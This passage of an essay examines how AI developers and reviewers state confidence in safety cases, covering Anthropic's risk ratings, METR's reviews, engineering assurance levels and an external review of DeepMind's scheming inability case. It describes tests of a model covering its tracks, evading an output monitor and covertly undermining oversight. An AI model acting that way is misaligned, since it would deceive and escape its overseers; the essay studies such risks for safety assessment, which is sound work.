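A single rating cannot express that verdict. METR agreed with Anthropic about the likelihood but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Someone who heard only that an independent reviewer had agreed with "very low" would not have learned that METR found the evidence inadequate, and the February table had no caveat on that row.

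The difference matters when a developer is deciding whether to release a new model. METR could draw on weeks or months of public use because it published its reviews after release. The developer has no such record, so its safety case must rely on the evidence it presents. A method of argument that reached the right answer for Claude Opus 4.6 with inadequate support could reach the wrong one for a more capable successor, and the rating would look the same.

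METR's agreement in March and its agreement in May both relied partly on the lack of trouble since the model's release. The two reviews concern different risks, but they aren't wholly separate confirmations that Anthropic's methods work.

### A rating that absorbs the doubt

Anthropic's next full report, published on 14 August 2026, raised the rating for misalignment (the successor to the sabotage category) from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's argument indicated a very low risk, but the company chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown.

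Here, doubt about the evidence changed the word for the level of risk, so the two scales were not kept apart. Bayesians would defend the change, because if "risk" means expected harm, greater doubt about a small risk usually does raise it, as Bloomfield and colleagues showed. But readers can't tell from the new word why the rating changed. If the models had become more dangerous, the company would need better safeguards, whereas if the evidence had become weaker, better tests might bring the rating back down. The Axios headline *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reflected only the first explanation. February's phrase "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" would have allowed for both.

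The August argument itself is more formal than its predecessors. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, it defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to prevent. It then divides the main part of that risk into three kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product:

risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

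Anthropic graded most of these terms in words. For misalignment it already knows about, it rates the probability as high, because it has seen examples, but the expected harm and the unmitigated share as low. For unknown, severe misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, it rates the probability as "very low" and the unmitigated share as "somewhat low", but does not grade the harm.

Splitting the claim up like this lets a critic dispute one term and leave the others alone. But readers can't multiply the terms unless the words have numerical ranges. If "low" meant 5% to 20%, as "very unlikely" does in ICD 203, a low probability times a low unmitigated share would be between 0.25% and 4%. That is a sixteenfold range from only two terms, but if "low" is undefined, readers have no range at all and have to trust that the product is low enough.

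Addition is easier, and thezvi noticed a consequence. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is rated low in the argument. That risk is part of the total, which can't be smaller than any of its parts. The overall rating therefore had to be at least "low" whatever the rest of the argument showed, and the appeal to caution was unnecessary. This would have been obvious if the risks had been expressed as numbers.

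Many of the grades also depend on the same claim, that the models probably lack strong abilities to undermine oversight covertly. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this the most important claim in the argument. If it is wrong, the absence of observed problems is much weaker evidence, and several "low" grades become doubtful together. Grading each term separately hides this shared dependence unless the developer points it out, as thezvi notes the August report did.

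For automated research and development, Anthropic did state its confidence separately. In a passage about its most capable internal model, quoted by Axios, the company said it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". It explained that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. This is a good use of a confidence word, since the reader learns what has weakened and what kind of new evidence would help.

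The ratings were still easy to confuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's summary, describes the research and development rating as staying at "low", although February's table had "very low". The description is understandable, because February's executive summary had also called every risk "low".

The August report also retroactively revised one of February's ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic processed 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The February rating for known kinds of weapon had relied partly on such filters. According to ai.rud.is, the revised rating was worse but no higher than "low".

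Testing the filters would not have revealed this, because the false assumption was that they were switched on. February's table had rated this risk "very low but not negligible" without commenting on uncertainty. Of the three ratings without such a comment, METR had now found one inadequately supported and Anthropic had withdrawn another. Only the rating for new kinds of weapon, where the uncertainty was easiest to see, came with a warning. This suggests that a developer should state its confidence in every rating, including those that seem secure, and say how it checked the side-claims.

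### METR's November estimate

In November, METR revisited research and development with much more data. It had spent about 11 weeks analysing internal figures and interviewing staff, and had read both the public and private versions of the August report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

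In the spring, METR had accepted the conclusions but criticized the support for them. This time it criticized what the public report conveyed. Anthropic had fairly warned that it was less confident than before, but a statement of confidence doesn't indicate which way an estimate is likely to be wrong. Readers couldn't tell from it that the report was more likely to have understated the pace than overstated it.

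METR used both words and numbers to express its findings. As quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR judged that Anthropic was "likely" improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. It described the uncertainty as high and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also reported that benchmark scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

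The interval covers statistical error in the trend of the scores. The wider, rougher range, which METR marked as a subjective conclusion, also allows for doubt about whether those scores measure what matters. With both ranges, readers can see how much of the doubt is statistical and roughly how much METR added by judgement. They could not see this from the cone detector's hand-adjusted uncertainty.

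METR had seen no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would slow the acceleration over the next 12 months. It gave no figure for the chance of one. It said it was not confident in its assessment because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

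## Assurance levels

METR could give ranges for Anthropic's rate of progress because it had spent 11 weeks with the company's data and staff. A reviewer with three weeks and an ordinary user's access might also have written "likely", but on much less evidence. Many engineers therefore think a safety case should state a recognised assurance level, which grades the work instead of the conclusion.

Auditors can check such a grade because a published standard lists what each level requires, and buyers can use it to compare products without studying every safety case. The severity of the possible harm can also determine the level before anyone runs a test. Under ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers consider how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the car would be in a situation where that mattered, and whether the driver could keep control. They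 assume the vehicle has no internal safety mechanisms, according to Graydon in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*. The most serious hazards receive level D, which requires the most rigorous work, and the developer cannot switch to the less demanding level A because that work proves expensive.

This way of setting levels is awkward for general-purpose AI. When critical and trivial software share a computer, and nobody can prove that the trivial part won't interfere with the critical part, engineers commonly assign the higher level to both. A language model uses the same weights to suggest recipes and to answer questions about breaking into networks, so by that rule its most dangerous use would set the level for the whole model.

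### Rates, tasks and examinations

Standards attach levels to different things. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, gives each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs) a range of failure rates. For equipment that seldom has to act, such as an emergency shutdown system, the rate is the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. For equipment in constant use, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The last column below gives the number of failure-free tests needed to bring the 95% upper bound down to the top of the range for failures on demand, and is not part of the standard.

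| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean tests for a 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 | 29,956 |

Engineers can often estimate a hardware failure rate from records of how components wear out. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 instead lists techniques for developers to use at each safety integrity level (SIL). Developers must either apply the "highly recommended" techniques or explain to an assessor why they didn't. A SIL for software therefore combines a numerical failure target with a list of techniques, on the assumption that using the techniques will meet the target.

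DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, defines assurance levels without using failure rates. Its levels run from E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, to A, for software whose failure could kill many people. Each level sets objectives for development and testing. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make each decision come out both true and false, which takes two tests here. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

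The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, has seven levels that describe how deeply an independent laboratory examined a product. At the lowest level, the laboratory mostly checks that the product works as its documents describe. At the fourth, EAL4, it also studies the detailed design and the source code. The seventh requires a mathematically verified design. A higher level does not add any protection to the product, so a firewall certified at EAL2 may have the same defences as one certified at EAL4.

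Depending on the scheme, "Level 4" might mean that a system has less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or that somebody outside the company has read its code. A safety case that states a level has to name the scheme and explain what it grades.

### From level to confidence

Bloomfield and colleagues noticed that engineers use safety integrity levels (SILs) to indicate both the failure rate they have judged and their confidence in that judgement, and that people expect stronger proof for higher SILs.

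In Graydon's account, developers first use an assurance level to state how much confidence a system needs, given the harm it could do. Designers then use it to set the confidence each component needs. Because the level also determines the development and testing, it ends up as a rough indication of how much confidence the evidence justifies. A reader who sees "SIL 3" in a safety case should therefore check whether the developer means the confidence needed or the confidence achieved.

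The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 gave little guidance on confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues found that the software part never mentioned it, while the hardware part required 70% confidence in data from operating history. That is barely more than the confidence of an expert in their log-normal model, who was 67% sure of SIL 2 or better and whose average estimate lay on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 1. Lowering the claim by one level, to SIL 1 or better, would raise the expert's confidence to 99.9%.

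Safety assessors already allowed for their uncertainty by rule of thumb, often treating a system as SIL 1 when the evidence indicated SIL 2. Bloomfield and colleagues suggested deducting two or more levels where the argument rests mainly on expert judgement and on having followed the prescribed process, because they thought one level might not be enough.

The upper bounds alone would put system A, with 60 clean tests, in the SIL 1 range and system B, with 6,000, in the SIL 3 range. Deducting one level would leave B with SIL 2 and A with no level. But a 95% bound already allows for luck in a small sample, so deducting a level for that reason counts the same doubt twice. The deduction makes more sense as an allowance for what the bound leaves out, such as the possibility that the tests don't resemble real use.

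### The Sizewell B software

The best-documented case of lowering a claim is the protection software at Sizewell B. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) discusses it at length. The station's primary protection system has to shut down the reactor in an emergency. It had four redundant channels running identical copies of the software, so one programming error could disable all four. A secondary system with no computers backed it up.

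*Sizewell B*, a 1991 ministerial answer in the UK Parliament, stated that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate had decided that it could credit such software with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, but only if the developer fully met demanding conditions covering accepted standards, quality assurance, independent checking during development, tests of the installed system, and a separate independent assessment of the finished product. The inspectorate didn't think anyone could demonstrate a probability of 1 in 100,000 with the techniques of the time.

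Any shortfall against the conditions weakened the claim, and doubts about the quality of the software's development led to the weaker claim of 1 in 1,000. In IEC 61508 terms, the claim moved from the top of the SIL 4 range to the top of the SIL 3 range. This was acceptable because the station's safety analysis required only 1 in 1,000 from the computers, with 1 in 10,000 from the backup system.

Tests could have replaced some of this judgement, but they would have taken a long time. Each test of the protection system took about five minutes, according to Littlewood and colleagues. Showing with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, or 16 days of continuous running. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 160 days, and 1 in 100,000 more than four years. The simulator would also have to produce each kind of emergency as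 often as it occurs in reality, and the testers would have to judge every result correctly.

Weakening the claim by a factor of ten is convenient because it is one step on the scale, but the doubts about development don't justify choosing ten over three or fifty. Readers who see only the accepted figure of 1 in 1,000 can't tell that the regulators reached it by weakening a stronger claim.

### AI Assurance Levels

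*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI. Each level includes the access provided at the lower ones.

| Level | Length | Main access | Confidence it is said to justify | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, with some safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Some: no glaring problems in the system examined | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any concealment |
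| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; safety cases, logs and computing records; staff interviews | Moderate: conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside all models; training data; any decision or process | High: the conclusion is very likely true | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
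| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Very high, even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The level applies to the auditor's conclusion, favourable or not, so an audit could give high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. This separates the strength of the evidence from the verdict, much as stating confidence separately from likelihood does. The scale also covers whether the company has misled its examiners, a doubt that no number of tests addresses. An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can find mistakes but is unlikely to find deliberate deception.

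Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. METR's review of Anthropic in November had roughly the length and access of AAL-2 but concentrated on the pace of research, whereas an AAL-2 audit would cover the company's safety practices more broadly.

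The AAL definitions mostly describe inputs, such as time, access and methods. The stated confidence is what Brundage and colleagues expect those inputs to produce. That expectation is reasonable, since an auditor who can read the logs will catch things an outside tester can't. But they have no record of how often conclusions at each level turn out to be right, and only early pilots at AAL-1 had taken place when they wrote.

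### Who did the testing

R-BED, Srivastava's deployment scheme, uses a narrower scale that grades only the evaluator's independence. Evidence is I0 if it comes from the team that builds or operates the system, I1 if it comes from a separate team in the same reporting line, and I2 if it comes from a department with its own reporting line. I3 evidence comes from an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. A laboratory hoping for repeat business from the developer might not meet that condition. R-BED does not allow deployment on I0 evidence alone if the system could cause severe or irreversible harm.

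Srivastava grades safeguards on another scale. A safeguard is L0 if it exists, L1 if a review has found its design sound, L2 if its measured performance meets a threshold fixed in advance, and L3 if an evaluator at I2 or I3 has verified that measurement. Even L0 needs checking, as Anthropic's missing contractor filters showed. Unlike most assurance levels, L2 depends on a statistical bound, so a developer who runs too few tests can't reach it.

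Keeping the scales separate preserves information. If system B's own developer ran its 6,000 tests and an independent laboratory ran system A's 60, B would have a bound of 0.05% from an I0 evaluator, and A would have a bound of 4.9% from an I3 evaluator. Some readers would worry more about B's conflict of interest, and others about A's small sample. Giving each system a single grade would mean deciding for readers which concern matters more.

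Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, set out the security and safeguards that a model needs, given how dangerous its capabilities could be. They do not grade the strength of evidence. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3 protections, but applied them in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule this out. Inconclusive evidence therefore led to a higher safety level, although it would have earned a lower grade on a scale of evidence.

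### Whether higher levels bring fewer failures

Most people who rely on an assurance level assume that systems at higher levels fail less often. Littlewood and colleagues examined this assumption for the British nuclear industry by reviewing about two dozen standards and visiting aircraft, railway and nuclear organisations. They found encouraging results in aviation, where software had run for years in hundreds of aircraft without failing.

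It is hard to say how much of that record is due to the levels. Aircraft makers would presumably take great care over flight-control software under any standard, and nobody builds the same system at both level A and level C to compare them. Each extra requirement probably removes some class of fault, but Littlewood and colleagues found no way to tell how much this improves reliability. They called the effect of relaxing the requirements for less critical software "in general unpredictable". They concluded that meeting the standards of the time did not by itself show that a system was fit for purpose, and asked for more empirical evidence on which engineering techniques work.

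They also prefer direct evidence to indirect evidence, other things being equal, and a level earned by following a process is indirect evidence about the product. Clean tests of the product are direct evidence, although they may be too few or unrealistic.

Later proposals have not solved this problem. Graydon describes a scheme by Weaver that assigns each claim in a safety argument a level from 1 to 4 and provides tables for combining the levels. Two claims at level 3 that support a conclusion in different ways can together raise it to level 4. This is plausible because different kinds of evidence are less likely to share a flaw. However, Weaver offered no evidence that the tables were sound and advised using them only with further justification.

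Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 security certificate in 2002, and the following year the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in the operating system. The certificate was not false, but the evaluation had assumed a well-managed system with no hostile users, and the internet did not meet those conditions. Someone who saw only "EAL4" would have missed the assumption that mattered most. An AI company could make the same mistake with a certificate for a model that examiners tested only on ordinary users' requests.

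### What the grade leaves out

The same level can also cover very different amounts of testing. Anywhere from 299 to 2,994 tests with no failures gives a bound in the SIL 2 range, so two developers could state the same level when one had done ten times as much testing. Testing of System B could have stopped at 2,995 tests, about half the total, and the bound would still have been in the SIL 3 range. The AALs don't specify a number of tests. An auditor could spend three weeks on 60 requests or on 6,000 and call either one an AAL-1 audit.

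Assurance levels are also difficult to compare between schemes. Littlewood and colleagues found it hard to tell whether level B in aviation was equivalent to SIL 2, or to software in the nuclear industry's "safety-related" class. Assurance levels allow easy comparison only within one scheme, and AI developers have not yet settled on one.

Defenders reply that levels exist to govern the work, which matters most where tests can't settle the question. Nobody could run enough tests before a system enters service to confirm a rate of one dangerous failure per billion hours, so regulators have to ask what else the developer did. Littlewood and colleagues criticize levels but accept part of this argument. They see a logical case for putting more effort into finding faults in more critical systems, because it limits at least some of the causes of uncertainty. Developers can address the objection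 that levels hide test counts by printing the counts next to the level.

That answers the complaint about test counts better than the complaint about failures. Decades of successful flying support aviation's lists of tasks, even if nobody can separate the effect of each task. Language models have no comparable list or record. In 1998 Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems at all, because the networks' behaviour could be unpredictable and hard to validate, so the record they admired came from a very different kind of software. For now, an AI assurance level mainly describes what the examiners did. A line such as "AAL-1, three weeks, evaluator independence I3, 0 failures in 6,000 English requests" would take up little more room than the level alone and would show the reader what the grade is based on.

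## An argument that leaves no credible doubt

A developer can complete every task an assurance level requires and still write a safety case whose conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International therefore judge a safety case by the strength of its argument. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they ask for "indefeasible" confidence, which means the developer must have examined every credible doubt and answered it well enough that none could change the decision. This standard also gives developers a rule for when to stop gathering evidence, which Keynes had not found.

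Their best argument for this approach is that an argument can support predictions that tests alone can't. With a uniform prior, system B's 6,000 clean tests give it only a 0.6% chance of getting through its next million requests without a failure. Suppose instead that engineers have good reasons to be 90% confident that a system has no dangerous fault at all. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), a longer report by Bloomfield and Rushby, gives the chance of surviving n demands, where c is that confidence and f is the failure rate if there is a fault:

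chance of no failure = c + (1 − c)(1 − f)^n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't, so the chance never falls below 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby think this explains why regulators have been able to certify aircraft that nobody could have tested for long enough.

The method is harder to apply to language models. In the same report, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that finding such reasons after the fact may be infeasible for systems that use machine learning, because these systems lack the structure and design that would supply them. An AI developer who applies the method honestly may often find that the case is incomplete.

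### Valid steps and true premises

The first stage checks validity. Every claim must rest on other claims, on evidence or on a stated assumption, and all of them must connect to a single top-level claim. Software can check this from the diagram without interpreting the words. To make this check easier, Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of step, such as splitting a claim into parts or replacing a claim about a design with one about the finished product.

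The second stage, soundness, needs human judgement. The premises must be true, and each step must be deductive, meaning that the larger claim has to be true if the smaller claims and side-claims are. Many safety cases use weaker steps, in which the smaller claims only strongly suggest the larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby object that such a step must be missing something, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw. The seven-day claim about cyberattacks was missing the side-claim that each stage begins as soon as the previous one ends.

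To be sound, an argument must also justify the step from evidence to claim. Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". For system B, the measured claim is that testers sent 6,000 requests and recorded no usable help. The useful claim is that B fails on less than 0.1% of the requests it will receive. Inferring the second claim from the first requires a theory of sampling and a side-claim that the tests represent real use.

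They use a story from the Second World War to illustrate the danger of merging the two. When the US Army Air Force was deciding where to add armour to its planes, it found that returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, because he realised that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back to be counted. An AI developer's log of attacks could mislead in the same way if it left out successful attacks that nobody noticed.

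### How much the evidence changes belief

The developer next has to show that the evidence is strong enough. The obvious measure is P(C | E), the probability of the claim C given the evidence E. But that probability may be high only because the claim already seemed likely. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer confirmation measures, which compare the probability before and after the evidence. Two of the simplest are:

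Keynes's measure = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

difference measure = P(C | E) − P(C)

Both are positive if the evidence supports the claim, zero if it is irrelevant and negative if it counts against the claim. The table uses base-10 logarithms. For systems A and B, the claim is that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and the prior is uniform.

| Situation | P(C) before | P(C) after | Keynes's measure | Difference |
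|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer was already nearly sure | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Neutral reviewer becomes confident | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Sceptical reviewer becomes less so | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| System A, 60 clean tests | 0.001 | 0.059 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| System B, 6,000 clean tests | 0.001 | 0.998 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The reviewer in the first row ends up 99% sure, but almost none of that confidence comes from the evidence. A report that gave only the final probability would not show this.

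In the middle rows, Keynes's measure ranks the sceptic's evidence well above the neutral reviewer's, while the difference measure ranks it well below. Keynes's measure also gives system A a high score, although the claim about A is still about 94% likely to be false. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation measures can rank evidence differently, but expect the measures to agree when the evidence is strong, as these two do for B.

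They work through the second row themselves and call its 0.26 "rather lukewarm". That seems harsh, because a claim that starts at 0.50 can never score more than 0.30, even if the evidence proves it. A single threshold on Keynes's measure would therefore be harder to meet for plausible claims than for implausible ones. A third measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used for codebreaking, is the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds, and it has no such ceiling. The neutral reviewer's odds rise from 1 to 9, which scores 0.95. To calculate this measure from scratch, an assessor has to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, which is a useful discipline for anyone who hopes the claim is true.

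Bloomfield and Rushby want the weight of evidence to pass a threshold, but they don't set one. They advise against making any number a rigid criterion and suggest that assessors experiment with figures first, then express their judgment in words. A developer who reports that the evidence passed a threshold should therefore report who chose the threshold and whether they chose it before seeing the results.

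Even a high score can mislead when a claim has several parts. Learning that a playing card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4, which scores 1.11 on Keynes's measure. The ace of hearts is red, but learning that the card is an ace does not change the probability that it is red. Similarly, clean tests in English raise the probability that a system is safe in both English and Welsh, but may provide no evidence that it is safe in Welsh. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require separate support for each part.

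### Why a different kind of evidence adds more

Suppose a developer already has one body of evidence, E1, and is considering a second, E2. The rules of probability give the factor by which E2 would raise confidence in the claim:

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The factor is large when E2 would be surprising given only E1 but expected if the claim is also true. More tests of the same kind rarely meet that condition, because after 6,000 clean results, another is already expected.

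Suppose, using invented figures, that system B's clean tests in English have left a reviewer 80% sure that it is safe in real use. If B is unsafe, its weakness probably lies somewhere that English requests don't reach. A second batch of English requests might then come back clean 99% of the time if B is safe and 95% if it isn't. A clean batch would raise the reviewer's confidence only from 80% to 81%.

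The developer could instead hire a skilled red team to attack B in a dozen languages. Suppose a safe system would withstand the attack 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If B withstands it, confidence that B is safe rises from 80% to 95%.

A different kind of evidence isn't enough by itself. If the red team were so weak that an unsafe system would withstand it 80% of the time, the same result would raise confidence only to 82%. Before gathering new evidence, a developer should ask how likely an unsafe system would be to produce the same result.

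### Answering doubts or accepting them

Once the developer has built the case, developers and reviewers try to break it by looking for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to the hazards that engineers look for in a system, and regard the search as a guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

When someone attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, count as unsupported. The claim regains its support once the developer refutes the defeater or fixes the flaw, and a record of how they did so helps later reviewers who have the same doubt. This rule suits safety decisions because a single serious doubt is enough to stop approval, however many tests the system has passed.

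The risk of accepting a residual doubt depends on how likely the developer is to be wrong in dismissing it, and on the worst that could follow. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | May it remain in the final case? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold for concern | No |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if manageable |
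| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose combined risk is below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind are below the threshold | Yes |

If graders had to make close calls on some of system B's replies, each call might be a minor doubt, and ten of these might be manageable but not a hundred. Having no tests in Welsh would probably be a significant doubt for a service meant for Wales.

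A case that passes every stage is sound, but soundness is a yes-or-no verdict, so, like an assurance level, it can be the same for 3,000 tests without a failure as for 6,000. Bloomfield and Rushby treat a probability for the whole argument as optional and recommend including any failure rate that matters in the top-level claim. Readers would still need the test counts to see by what margin the evidence supports that claim.

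### Counting the doubts resolved

Eliminative argumentation, a related method, expresses confidence in a claim as a count of eliminated doubts. It follows Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists should establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) applies this idea to safety cases. If a safety case identifies n reasons to doubt a claim and eliminates i of them, confidence in the claim is i|n, read as "i out of n".

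One example is the claim that a medical device's keypad markings are unambiguous. An expert review found no ambiguities, and logs from user trials showed no errors. The analysis lists six doubts about this evidence, including that the experts might have reviewed an old design and that there might have been too few trials. Four of the six have been resolved, so confidence in the claim is 4|6. The remaining two are that the users might have been atypical and that the conditions of use might have been.

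A score of 4|6 doesn't mean that the claim has a 67% chance of being true, and Goodenough and colleagues stress that it "is not a fraction". One reason is that doubts differ in importance. In the invented cyber-risk case, Barrett and colleagues calculated that refuting one defeater would raise confidence in a claim by 0.08, and refuting another by only 0.03. The total also depends on how people word their doubts. Splitting "atypical users" into separate doubts about age, language and training would change 4|6 to 4|8 without changing the device. A developer could also add 94 trivial doubts, resolve them all and report 98|100 while the two doubts that matter are still open.

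Goodenough and colleagues are more interested in the unresolved doubts than in the total. The unresolved doubts are also more useful in a safety case, because a regulator who reads "We don't know whether the trial users were typical" can see what to ask for, which they couldn't work out from 4|6 alone.

Supporters of these methods disagree about whether resolving a doubt adds confidence or only restores the confidence that the doubt removed. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes both positions. The answer probably depends on what the reader believed beforehand. A reader who was already worried about atypical users has good reason to feel more confident once the developer resolves that doubt, while a reader who had never thought of the problem may end up only about as confident as they were before it was raised.

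Diemert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases. The most common ways of assessing confidence were reviewing the case, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. They came from the researchers' professional networks, so they may not be typical. Their preference shows that qualitative methods are usable but doesn't show that they lead to better decisions.

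### Grading the evidence on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. It is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. DeepMind reasoned that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows its own circumstances and can exploit that knowledge. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need.

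*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Bloomfield is one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0, so the review is a demonstration of the method rather than an independent trial.

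For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They graded the results as strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, or disconfirmation.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would require | Moderate confirmation |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate confirmation |
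| The model lacks the stealth of a highly skilled human | Weak confirmation |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak confirmation |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak confirmation |

The evidence gave moderate confirmation that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

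The two most informative stealth tests were one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to avoid a system monitoring its output. A very stealthy model should have done better on both. Failure on a third test, which involved breaking rules over a long task, could equally have come from poor planning. The reviewers noted that tools, memory and other software around a deployed model could make it stealthier than it was in the tests.

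The awareness tests show how repetition weakens evidence. In nine of the eleven, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. Once it had failed one of these, its failure on the other eight was not very surprising. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, so they would have missed any awareness that builds up over repeated use.

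The reviewers gave three reasons for not publishing numbers. The probabilities they would have needed were highly subjective, and the pieces of evidence overlapped. A more precise calculation also would not have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

These are good reasons, but words have problems too. In one place, the review describes two of the stealth tests, on exploiting patterns in oversight and on sabotaging decisions, as weak evidence about stealth. Elsewhere it says that they count weakly against DeepMind's claim. On the five-grade scale, the first description would be neutral and the second disconfirmation. This stage is meant to decide whether evidence is strong enough, but the reviewers reported that its outputs "were not directly useful", although the two people who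 weighed the evidence valued the exercise because it made them examine the tests from several angles.

The grades still help a reader decide what to ask for next. Another nine tests with configuration files would do little to raise the weak grades, but tests of the complete deployed system might raise them.

DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the review doesn't describe how DeepMind responded to the grades. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they applied the stricter standard that deployment requires. A weak grade would matter much less if the safety case were an exploratory research paper.

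### Who looks for the doubts

The obvious objection to this approach is that "no credible doubt" depends on who has looked for doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a case is no longer indefeasible if there may be unknown doubts, and no developer can prove that there are none. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always find more doubts and in practice stop when they judge they have resolved enough.

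The DeepMind review shows that the number of defeaters found depends on who looks for them. It lists 20 defeaters, of which DeepMind had already identified 10. If DeepMind had resolved all 10 of its own, it could have reported 10|10, and the reviewers would have changed that to 10|20 without any change to the model. Among the reviewers, those who knew more about AI, its evaluation and safety practice spotted more problems on a first reading.

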